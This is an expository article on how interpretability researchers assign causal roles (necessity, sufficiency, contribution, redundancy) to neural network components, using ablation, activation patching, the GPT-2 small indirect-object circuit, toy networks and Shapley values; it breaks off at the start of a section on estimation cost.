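# Causal roles of neural network components: contribution, conditional necessity, conditional sufficiency, redundancy and mediation

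## Networks as causal systems and the interventions made on them

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. In its basic experiment, which resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, researchers disable one part of the network, run the network again and measure how its behaviour changes. From such experiments they assign the part a causal role, usually "necessary" if the behaviour fails without it or "sufficient" if it is enough to produce the behaviour. Many parts fit neither label. Some add a little to a result that other parts mostly produce, some matter only once something else has failed, and others pass on a signal from earlier in the network.

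A component is any part of a network that a researcher can change separately from the rest. It may be a neuron, a layer, or a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for a given input). In language models it is most often an attention head.

### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at every token position. Each layer computes an update from this total and adds it back. The two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. After the last layer,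 the network converts the total at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. If x is the residual stream before a layer's attention step and h₁(x), …, h₁₂(x) are the outputs of its heads, the stream after the step is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). Each head's direct contribution to the logits is therefore a separate term in a sum, apart from a final rescaling of the whole vector. Indirect contributions are harder to separate because every later component takes the total as input. Changing a head in layer 3 alters the input to everything from layer 4 onward, so the resulting change in the output combines the change in that head's direct contribution with the effects of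 changes in later components.

### Setting a value

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a neural network as such a model, in which each activation is a variable and the network's arithmetic is the rule. To intervene, a researcher replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value, and the rest of the network then computes as usual with the new value. Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for this operation.

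Setting a value differs from observing it. Prompts on which a head is very active may differ from other prompts in many ways, so a correlation between that head's activity and the output doesn't establish what caused the output. The intervention do(X = x) keeps the prompt the same and changes only X. Researchers in medicine and economics can seldom do this cleanly. In a network it takes a few lines of code, because a forward pass (one run from input to output) is deterministic and every intermediate value can be read and overwritten. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where no one can measure or manipulate the small variables so precisely.

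The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a small network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one of its hidden units, L3, holds the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5, the network outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it outputs 15, and L3 should hold 4 + 5 = 9 if the hypothesis is right. The experimenter then copies the value of L3 from the second run into the first, which should change the first run's output to 9 + 5 = 14. If it does, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis, and agreement on all inputs would establish it. Correct sums alone could not establish it, because a network with a different internal method would produce the same sums.

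### The task and the score

Much of the evidence on causal roles comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Choosing the name that occurs only once solves the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated prompts of this form from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Working backwards from the logits, they traced the task to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Such a set of components, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

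| Group | Heads | What they do in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
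| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | compensate when the name movers are gone |

The result is four years old and concerns a model far smaller than those now in use, but it is still used as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose IOI because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and there is a published circuit to compare with. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit and several of its head groups, which suggests how familiar the case has become.

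A causal experiment also needs a score, a continuous measure of the behaviour. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Under the softmax, this equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words. The logit difference excludes those words and compares only the two names.

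The logit difference can also reveal components that work against the right answer, which probability can overlook. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the IOI heads with several scores. With the same method of intervention, they found both negative name movers using the logit difference, but only one using the probability of the right name. This is one reason they recommend the logit difference.

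### Ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablating a component means overwriting its activation so that it no longer carries its information about the prompt. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that zeroing after the layer mixes its heads together does not isolate one head, so an attention head's activation has to be overwritten before that step. The experimenter also has to choose a value to replace the original activation.

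*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a prompt x into its mean μ over a reference set of prompts and the deviation δ(x) from that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Other methods take the replacement output from a second prompt or search for the least harmful constant, and each measures a somewhat different effect.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
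|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | What does the network do if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | the component's average over a reference set | What does it do if the component responds to every prompt alike? |
| Resample | the component's value on another prompt, drawn at random | What does it do if the component carries information about the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | its value on a matched prompt that lacks the relevant feature | What does it do if only that feature is missing from the component? |
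| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest loss | How well could the network do with no information from the component? |

Usage varies: some papers also call the counterfactual kind resample ablation.

Zero ablation is the simplest form of ablation to carry out but the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suggested that later components may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset, which zeroing removes along with the information.

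The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which head looks more important. Suppose a network chooses between two names, each of them right on half the prompts, and its score is the sum of two signals in favour of the right name. Head Q supplies a signal worth 1. A later layer has a signal worth 3, which it multiplies by the output of head P, and P outputs 1 on every prompt. The intact score is 4. Zeroing P removes the later layer's signal and lowers the score by 3, while zeroing Q lowers it by 1, so P looks more important under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, Q looks more important. Replacing P's output with its mean of 1 changes nothing, but Q's output points to one name on half the prompts and to the other on the rest, so its mean is zero and replacing it still lowers the score by 1. Both measurements are correct, because the later layer needs P's constant output to work,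 but that output carries no information about which name is right.

Measurements on real heads also depend on the ablation method. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts and ranked them by the resulting loss. They used the counterfactual ranking as their reference because matched prompts disrupt the network least. The zero-ablation ranking correlated with it at 0.590, and the mean-ablation ranking at 0.825.

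Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and by 36.3 under mean ablation, while general performance fell by 1.0 under both. Because the paper uses zero ablation as its standard knockout, the comparison confirms that five heads already selected are important under both methods, but it doesn't show whether mean ablation would have selected the same five.

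Mean ablation requires choosing a reference set, the prompts over which activations are averaged. An average over IOI prompts would preserve whatever they all have in common, including the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. To remove this information but keep the grammar, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each template so that activations at a noun's position were not mixed with those at a verb's.

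Li and Janson start from a different worry. Overwriting an activation can hurt the network in two ways. It deletes information, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never arose in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the component's activation with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss

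E[ L( M(X with the component set to a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the output of the intact network on a random prompt X from the task and L measures how far the altered output departs from it. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than a*. By definition, a* is at least as good as any other constant, including zero and the mean. The expected loss under resampling is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. On IOI, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. If these figures are typical, much of the loss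 measured by ordinary ablation comes from the inserted value.

Optimal ablation does not eliminate spoofing, since any constant may carry some information to the later layers. It also has the same problem with reference sets. A constant fitted to IOI prompts can preserve information that is useful on all of them, so the ablation measures the loss of information that varies within the task.

### Patching between two runs

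Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second run of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen way. For IOI, the clean prompt can be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer to "John".

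In noising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt and overwrites one component's value with its saved corrupted value. The model then recomputes everything after that component. A fall in the score means the patch has disturbed the behaviour. Noising is thus a form of ablation that uses the counterfactual value as the replacement.

Denoising goes the other way. The saved activations come from the clean run, and the researcher writes one of them into a run on the corrupted prompt. This is insertion: the component brings its clean information into a network that otherwise lacks it, and the question is how much of the behaviour returns. The two directions support different claims and can pick out different components. Zhang and Nanda express the outcome of denoising as a fraction,

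(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean score completely.

A patch can only reveal components that carry information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the IOI sentence. Replacing the names while keeping the grammar reveals components that represent which names occur. Exchanging the two names throughout the sentence changes the correct answer but not its position, so it reveals components that track the answer's identity rather than its position. Using a corrupted prompt in which no name repeats also reveals components that detect repetition. All three changes miss heads that register only that the sentence is English, or that a name should come next, because that information is the same in both prompts.

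The way the prompt is corrupted also affects which components patching finds. An older method keeps the words but adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing the token by another name, on 500 IOI prompts, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, token replacement found one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise found no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, and they prefer token replacement. Neither method recovered the whole circuit by patching one head at a time.

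### Keeping only a chosen set

The most drastic ablation removes everything except a chosen set of components. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit this way, mean-ablating the attention heads outside it and keeping the circuit's own heads running at the token positions where they had found them active. The logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the intact model's 3.56. They left the MLPs untouched as part of the background, which is the state of all the components other than those under test. But the model needed the MLPs, and could no longer do the task when every MLP after the first layer was knocked out.

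A single notation covers these experiments. Let N be the full set of components open to ablation and S any subset of it. Then v(S) is the average score when the components in S are intact and all the others in N are ablated. "Intact" means that a component still computes its output by its own rule, from whatever input now reaches it. The damage from removing a set T is

damage(T) = v(N) − v(N without T).

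For IOI, where N is the set of attention heads, v(N) is 3.56 and v(circuit) is about 3.10. In the invented network above, N is {P, Q} and v(N) is 4. The damage from removing P is 3 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation, so a value of v is meaningful only if we specify the replacement value, the set of prompts and the score.

Noising one component c gives damage({c}) directly, with the corrupted activation as the replacement. Denoising c does not give v({c}), because the inserted activation comes from a clean run and so reflects the clean computation of every earlier component, and later components can still respond to it. In v({c}), all other components are ablated, and c computes its output from the ablated activations it receives.

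## Why yes-or-no necessity and sufficiency fail for distributed networks

In logic, when the conditional "if P, then Q" is true, P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door. If everyone who opens it in the normal way has used the key, then using the key is necessary for opening it that way. The conditional must hold without exception, so a single normal opening without the key would refute it.

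Laboratory scientists use "necessary" and "sufficient" more loosely. They call a part necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. Such claims cover only the cases tested and often involve a cut-off. *Inference of a Boolean Network From Causal Logic Implications*, for example, counts one element of a biological network as necessary for another if knocking out the first leaves the second with no activity, or with activity below a threshold.

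Removal and insertion also have different backgrounds. Let R be the score after removing a component from the intact network, I the score after inserting it into a run that lacks the behaviour, and t the threshold at which the behaviour counts as present. The component is necessary if R < t and sufficient if I ≥ t. It can be both only if R < t ≤ I, so inserting this one component must produce a higher score than all the others produce without it. Few components can meet this condition in a network that spreads a computation over many of them.

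### From command neurons to a dispute over words

Biologists had long used the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" before two neurobiologists, Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss, made them a test for single neurons. In the 1970s, many of their colleagues called any cell a "command neuron" if stimulating it evoked a behaviour. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990), in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, recalled that a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* had seemed an ideal candidate. However, stimulating it only modified activity that was already under way and never evoked a behaviour. Some researchers still called such cells command neurons, and Kupfermann and Weiss decided that the term needed a proper definition.

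*The command neuron concept* (1978) defines a command neuron as one that is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. The experimenter records how the neuron fires during the stimulus and the behaviour, then removes it and checks that the stimulus no longer elicits the response. Finally, the experimenter fires the neuron in its normal pattern and checks that the complete behaviour follows. The paper calls a group of neurons a "command system" if the group passes these tests together but no member passes them alone. A member that elicits part of the behaviour when fired alone is a "command element". One that elicits nothing alone but alters what the others produce is a "modulatory element".

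About 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience use the phrase "necessary and sufficient", according to a 2018 editorial in Nature. Command neurons that meet the strict definition are rare. The blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) cites a count of three, one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017), Gomez-Marin distinguishes what experimenters do from what they say and mean. An experimenter who activates a circuit and sees the behaviour has found one condition that was enough to produce it in that animal and setting. The claim "circuit X is sufficient" leaves out the setting. Gomez-Marin would call such a condition "relatively sufficient", because its effect depends on everything else that was in place. He would call a necessary condition "contingent necessary", because other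 conditions might have led to the same behaviour. He adds that most such claims hold only after averaging over trials and animals.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, went further and called the usage a logical fallacy. A condition that defines something is both necessary and sufficient for it. For example, every square has four equal sides and four equal angles, and every polygon with these properties is a square. But a gene can be sufficient for a process without being necessary, if a second gene does the same job. They recommend "indispensable" and "inducing" instead.

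Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase to summarise two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds to it, rather than to define anything, and that their readers know either experiment needs a living organism. They concede that a removal without effect is hard to interpret, since another gene or circuit may have compensated. They also agree that the phrase is ambiguous for a population of neurons, because some members may account for the effect of activation and others for the effect of inhibition. In one of their examples, a pair of neurons controls feeding in the fruit fly. Activating one neuron might be enough to start feeding, although stopping it requires inhibiting both. The same ambiguity arises when a researcher ablates and inserts a whole set of attention heads.

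Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, attributes the problem to the complexity of the systems being studied. Some of the earliest studies of this kind examined invertebrate circuits only a synapse or two away from a very simple behaviour. In a larger brain, many circumstances are jointly sufficient for a behaviour, but none is sufficient alone. The effect of activating one region can depend on the chemical state of the regions downstream, which experimenters usually haven't measured, so a slightly different experiment can lead to the opposite conclusion. Lindsay concludes that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim."

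Replacing "necessary" with "indispensable" and "sufficient" with "inducing" would not solve this problem, because "indispensable" is still a yes-or-no label and "inducing" still omits the conditions. Researchers can state those conditions exactly, at least in an artificial network.

### Five components with the same verdict

A small invented network shows how much the labels can hide. It has five components, a, b, c, d and e, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Its score is

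3·max(a, b) + 2·c·d + e,

and the behaviour counts as present at a score of 4 or more. With all five components present, the score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

Removing a or b alone changes nothing, because max(a, b) is still 1. Removing c or d alone makes the product c·d zero and lowers the score by 2. Removing e lowers it by 1. For the insertions, the experimenter starts with all five absent, which gives a score of 0, and switches on one at a time. Either a or b alone gives 3, and e gives 1. Either c or d alone gives 0, because c·d is zero unless both are present.

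| Component | Score after removing it | Score after inserting it alone | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 3 | no | no |
| b | 6 | 3 | no | no |
| c | 4 | 0 | no | no |
| d | 4 | 0 | no | no |
| e | 5 | 1 | no | no |

Removing any one component leaves a score of at least 4, and inserting any one gives at most 3, so all five count as neither necessary nor sufficient. A circuit made only of components that passed at least one test would be empty. Yet the five together produce the whole score. Components a and b are substitutes for each other, c and d work only as a pair, and e adds one point whatever the others do.

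### Overdetermination

Components a and b are a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research systematically misses causes of this kind.

1. Most causal methods in interpretability rely on a counterfactual test: a component is a cause if changing it changes the output. The test comes from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it.
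2. Overdetermined effects defeat this test. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Without Suzy's rock it would have shattered anyway, and likewise without Billy's, so by the test neither rock broke the bottle.
3. Neural networks contain many components that act at the same time, and some of them have similar effects. A layer with n neurons supplies n simultaneous causes to whatever comes later. Previous work has found redundancy to be common in trained networks, and developers can prune a model or train a smaller copy of it without much loss.
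4. Testing components one at a time will therefore overlook some of them, and nobody knows how many or of what kind.

For similar effects to hide a component, the argument also needs a later component whose response levels off. If two neurons each add 3 points to a score, removing either lowers the score by 3 points, and the test finds both. Mueller describes two neurons, A₁ and A₂, that each raise a later neuron B nearly to its ceiling, so that the two together raise it little further. Suppose B's output is the logistic function of 8·(A₁ + A₂) − 4. The output is 0.018 with both neurons off, 0.982 with one on and above 0.999 with both on. Removing one neuron then lowers the output by about 0.018, which could easily be mistaken for noise, while removing both lowers it by about 0.982.

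How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them causes a measurable loss. Researchers have found a related pattern called preemption, in which one component produces the effect and also keeps a second one from acting. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example. Mueller expects ablation to find the first component but to miss the second until the first is removed. Ablation can find the first only if the second compensates incompletely, because full compensation would leave no loss to measure.

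He advises inserting components as well as removing them. This would help in the five-component network, because a and b have the smallest removal effects and the largest insertion effects. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that the two measurements can diverge in this way. The effect of patching depends on how much a component's value differs between two prompts, while the effect of ablation depends on a quantity specific to one of them. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the other. If the difference in each of n components is large enough to flip a decision, patching any one of them will flip it, even if no single ablation does.

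### Threshold, prompts and replacement value

Mueller argues that researchers reintroduce a yes-or-no account of causes when they keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cut-off. This responds to the possible objection that such an account was never meant for neural networks, because they are continuous. In the five-component network, moving the cut-off changes whether each component counts as a cause.

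| Behaviour counts as present from a score of | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a, b, e |
| 3 | none | a, b |
| 4 | none | none |
| 5 | c, d | none |
| 6 | c, d, e | none |

No threshold makes any component both necessary and sufficient, because no component's insertion score exceeds its removal score. Researchers are just as free to choose the threshold for a real task. On IOI, a researcher could count the behaviour as present whenever the right name has the higher logit, meaning at any logit difference above 0. An ablation could then remove most of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, and the ablated component would still not count as necessary.

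Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on the choice of prompts. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a later component to predict country names. On prompts that contain both kinds of term, the two neurons look interchangeable. Suppose a and b are such a pair, and b is inactive on a share p of the prompts. On those prompts, removing a lowers the score to 3 and the behaviour fails, while on the rest the score stays at 6. The average score after removal is 6 − 3p, which falls below the threshold of 4 only when p is more than two thirds. If p is one half, the average is 4.5, so a researcher who applies the threshold to the average will conclude that a is unnecessary, although the behaviour fails without it on half of the prompts.

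The replacement value can also reverse a verdict about the same network. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the experimenter overwrites c with a value r between 0 and 1. The score becomes 3 + 2r + 1, or 4 + 2r, which is below 5 only if r is below 0.5. Zero ablation sets r = 0 and gives a score of 4, so c is necessary. If c is present on three quarters of the reference prompts, mean ablation sets r = 0.75 and gives a score of 5.5, so c is not necessary.

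### The labels come apart in real models

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, ran both tests on the same components of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, images from a set of 50 national flags and asked for each country's capital. As a control, they asked the same question with a plain grey image. They kept only the flags for which the model answered correctly when shown the flag and incorrectly when shown the grey image.

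The components were directions in activation space, each corresponding to one token of the vocabulary. The directions for Canada include "maple" as well as "Canada". For each country, the researchers selected up to 35 directions, one at a time, to reconstruct the difference between the model's state on that country's flag and its state on other flags. In the necessity test, they ran the model on the flag and overwrote its activations along these directions with values from the grey run. If the answer became wrong, the directions counted as necessary for that example. In the sufficiency test, they wrote the flag's values along these directions into the grey run and checked whether the model gave the right capital.

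Insertion recovered the right answer in about 85% of examples, but the directions passed both tests in only 15%, so in roughly 70% they were sufficient without being necessary. Huang and Wang suggest that other components may also support the original answer. Removing the directions also leaves the rest of each activation vector unchanged, so some information about the country may remain there. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it used a small sample of one question about at most 50 flags.

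The results also depended on the choice of directions. Directions for the capital gave a higher necessity rate than directions for the country with every set tested, and with the broader sets of capital directions, most examples that passed the necessity test also passed the sufficiency test. Country directions drawn only from forms of the country's name almost never passed the necessity test and rarely recovered the answer.

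They repeated the country experiment, with up to 25 directions per country, on nine models from three families. In every model, fewer examples passed both tests than passed the sufficiency test, but this shows little because the number passing both can never be higher. Within each family, the necessity rate fell as the models grew, which suggests that larger models depended less on this particular set of directions. The sufficiency rate rose with size in two families and fell in the third.

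Two insertion tests can give conflicting results about sufficiency. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), paired patching, which uses a matched counterfactual example, restored almost nothing through the activations at text positions in object recognition. However, patching the whole trajectory of the text activations by itself gave the right answer at least 81% of the time on natural images and every time on synthetic ones.

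A brain region can likewise appear unnecessary for a function yet be sufficient for it. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories, and researchers who relied on them might never have discovered that it can be sufficient. A finding that a region is unnecessary holds only under a defined set of conditions.

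### What a patching result establishes

Recent papers still call components necessary and sufficient. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines features that are active both when a model predicts an answer and when it writes out its reasoning. Ablating these shared features lowered the probability of the answer. Patching in only these features gave an average recovery of 1.05, slightly more than the original probability, and the paper concludes that they are both necessary and sufficient. The comparison with the same number of random features supports the claim that these particular features matter. But a fall in probability shows only that the features contribute to the answer. Calling them necessary also requires a threshold below which the answer counts as lost.

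*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses "necessity" to mean the average change in a logit difference after removing features, and "sufficiency" to mean the average change after inserting them. Both measurements are useful, but neither is a yes-or-no property, so a reader who knows only the logical sense of the words will take them for stronger claims.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see a general mismatch between evidence and wording. In their case study "Sufficient ≠ Necessary", a researcher patches a set of components S, sees the behaviour change, and calls S *the* mechanism behind it. The patch shows that intervening on S is enough to shift the output on average over the prompts tested. Calling S the mechanism also implies that the behaviour would have failed without S and that no other set could have produced it. They recommend noising alongside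 denoising as a practical way to narrow this gap.

They also classify necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which average effects of interventions cannot support. This is a minor problem in a neural network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with S ablated and see whether the answer changes, at least for the chosen replacement value. Uniqueness is much harder to establish, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets, too many to test.

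Joshi and colleagues estimated how common the mismatch is by comparing the strength of wording in 186 claims from 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each claim. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study, and its result depends on how the raters mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto levels of causal strength. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

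### Where the binary terms still work

Anderson and Sternberg's defence also applies to neural networks, as long as a paper describes the experiment. "Head 9.6 is necessary" is acceptable shorthand if the paper gives the replacement value, the prompts and the threshold alongside it.

The terms also suit small circuits in which each part has its own job. *ApproxBrain* (2026) tests simulated nervous systems built on maps of real neural wiring. In its walking circuit, each of three interneurons is necessary, and its partners cannot replace it. The circuit also passed the test for sufficiency on 32 held-out sets of simulation parameters. These results come from a simulator rather than an animal, and the paper found more than one sufficient subset.

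In larger networks, the labels "necessary" and "sufficient" apply at a bottleneck, a point through which all the relevant information has to pass, such as the complete residual stream between two layers of a transformer. When Huang and Wang replaced the model's whole state for one flag with its state for another, the model gave the second country's answer every time, on seven questions. But a whole residual stream is too coarse to explain much, and Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of single neurons, heads or features.

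A set of components can meet the condition R < t ≤ I when none of its members does. In the five-component network, removing a, b and e together leaves a score of 2, and inserting them together gives 4. At a threshold of 4, the set is therefore both necessary and sufficient, much like a command system in Kupfermann and Weiss's sense, even though c and d supply the other 2 of the intact network's 6 points.

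## Contributory roles: how much a component adds

At a threshold of 4, all five components of the invented network fail the tests for necessity and sufficiency, yet each of them changes the score in some circumstances. This weaker property defines a contributory role. Let S be any set of intact components that leaves out component i. The marginal effect of i in the background S is

v(S with i) − v(S),

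and i is contributory if this difference is non-zero in at least one background.

Each component of the five-component network has 16 backgrounds, because each of the other four may be present or absent. Component a adds 3 points in the eight backgrounds that lack b and nothing in the other eight. Component c adds 2 points in the eight backgrounds that contain d and nothing in the other eight, while e adds 1 point in all 16. All five are therefore contributory, whatever the threshold for the behaviour.

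The definition is easy to satisfy because a component contributes if it changes the score in even one background. Showing that a component never contributes would require testing every background, and a single head of GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴³ of them. Almost any part of a trained network probably shifts the score a little in at least one background, so the label is informative only when reported with the size of the effect and a comparison with noise.

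### Damage, direct effect and Shapley value

The simplest measure of how much a component adds is the damage from ablating it alone, which is its marginal effect in the intact network. In the example, the damage is 0 for a and b, 2 each for c and d, and 1 for the fifth component. These add up to 5, although the network's score is 6. The sum leaves out the 3 points that a and b supply, because either can supply them without the other, and it counts the 2 points from c and d twice.

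A component's direct effect is the change in the output when only its own term in the final sum changes and all later components keep their original values. In a transformer, researchers can estimate it from a single run by multiplying a head's output by the weights that convert the residual stream into logits. Direct effect and damage can differ widely. In the first section's invented network, head P switches on a later layer's signal. Its direct effect is zero, but zeroing it lowers the output by 3 points. A head can also have a large direct effect but cause little damage when ablated, if later components compensate.

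The Shapley value averages a component's marginal effect over many backgrounds. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Imagine starting with all n components ablated and restoring them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of component i is the average amount by which the score rises when i's turn comes:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(B with i) − v(B) ],

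where the sum runs over all n! orders and B is the set of components that come before i in each order.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the Shapley value to the parts of image classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou chose it because it is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies three conditions: a component that has no marginal effect in any background receives zero, two interchangeable components receive equal shares, and if the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares in those two. The shares always add up to v(N), the full network's score, minus the score with everything ablated, because restoring the components one at a time, in any order, takes the network from fully ablated to intact.

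In the example, whichever of a and b comes first adds 3 points and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1.5. Whichever of c and d comes second adds 2 points, so each has a value of 1. Component e always adds 1 point.

| Component | Damage when removed alone | Gain when inserted alone | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
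| a | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | ½ |
| b | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | ½ |
| c | 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| d | 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley values add up to 6. Each is also the midpoint between the damage and the gain, but only because no interaction in this network involves more than two components.

Components c and e have the same Shapley value, although c adds 2 with d and nothing without it, while e always adds 1. The Shapley value averages these marginal effects, so it measures the size of a contribution but does not identify a role. A researcher who wants to tell c from e has to look at the marginal effects before averaging them.

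A component's Shapley value also shrinks as the number of substitutes grows. If ten components could each supply the 3 points that a and b supply, each would have a value of only 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.5 would discard all ten. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra's string section. Each player has a small Shapley value because the others can cover if one is missing, but the section's total can be large.

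### Degree of responsibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have also graded causes by how close they come to being decisive. For an effect that either happens or doesn't, *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the effect depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6.

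At a threshold of 4, all five components in the example have a degree of one half, because each becomes decisive when one other component is removed. If b is removed, the behaviour depends on a, and if a is removed, it depends on b. If e is removed, it depends on both c and d. If c is removed, the score is 4, and removing e as well would bring it down to 3, below the threshold.

This measure also has the problem that its results depend on the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 5, the degrees become one half for a and b, 1 for c and d, and 0 for e, because e is no longer decisive in any background. The Shapley values of the score stay the same.

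*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) identifies another limitation of the degree of responsibility, which is that it depends only on the smallest group in which a player is decisive and not on how many such groups there are. The paper proposes a Shapley value that counts them all. For the yes-or-no behaviour at a threshold of 4, the Shapley values are about 0.37 for e, 0.20 for each of a and b, and 0.12 for each of c and d. Component e ranks highest because it needs only a or b to reach the threshold, whereas c also needs d. Turning the continuous score into a yes-or-no outcome has therefore changed the ranking, which is a reason to keep the continuous score.

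### What an estimate costs

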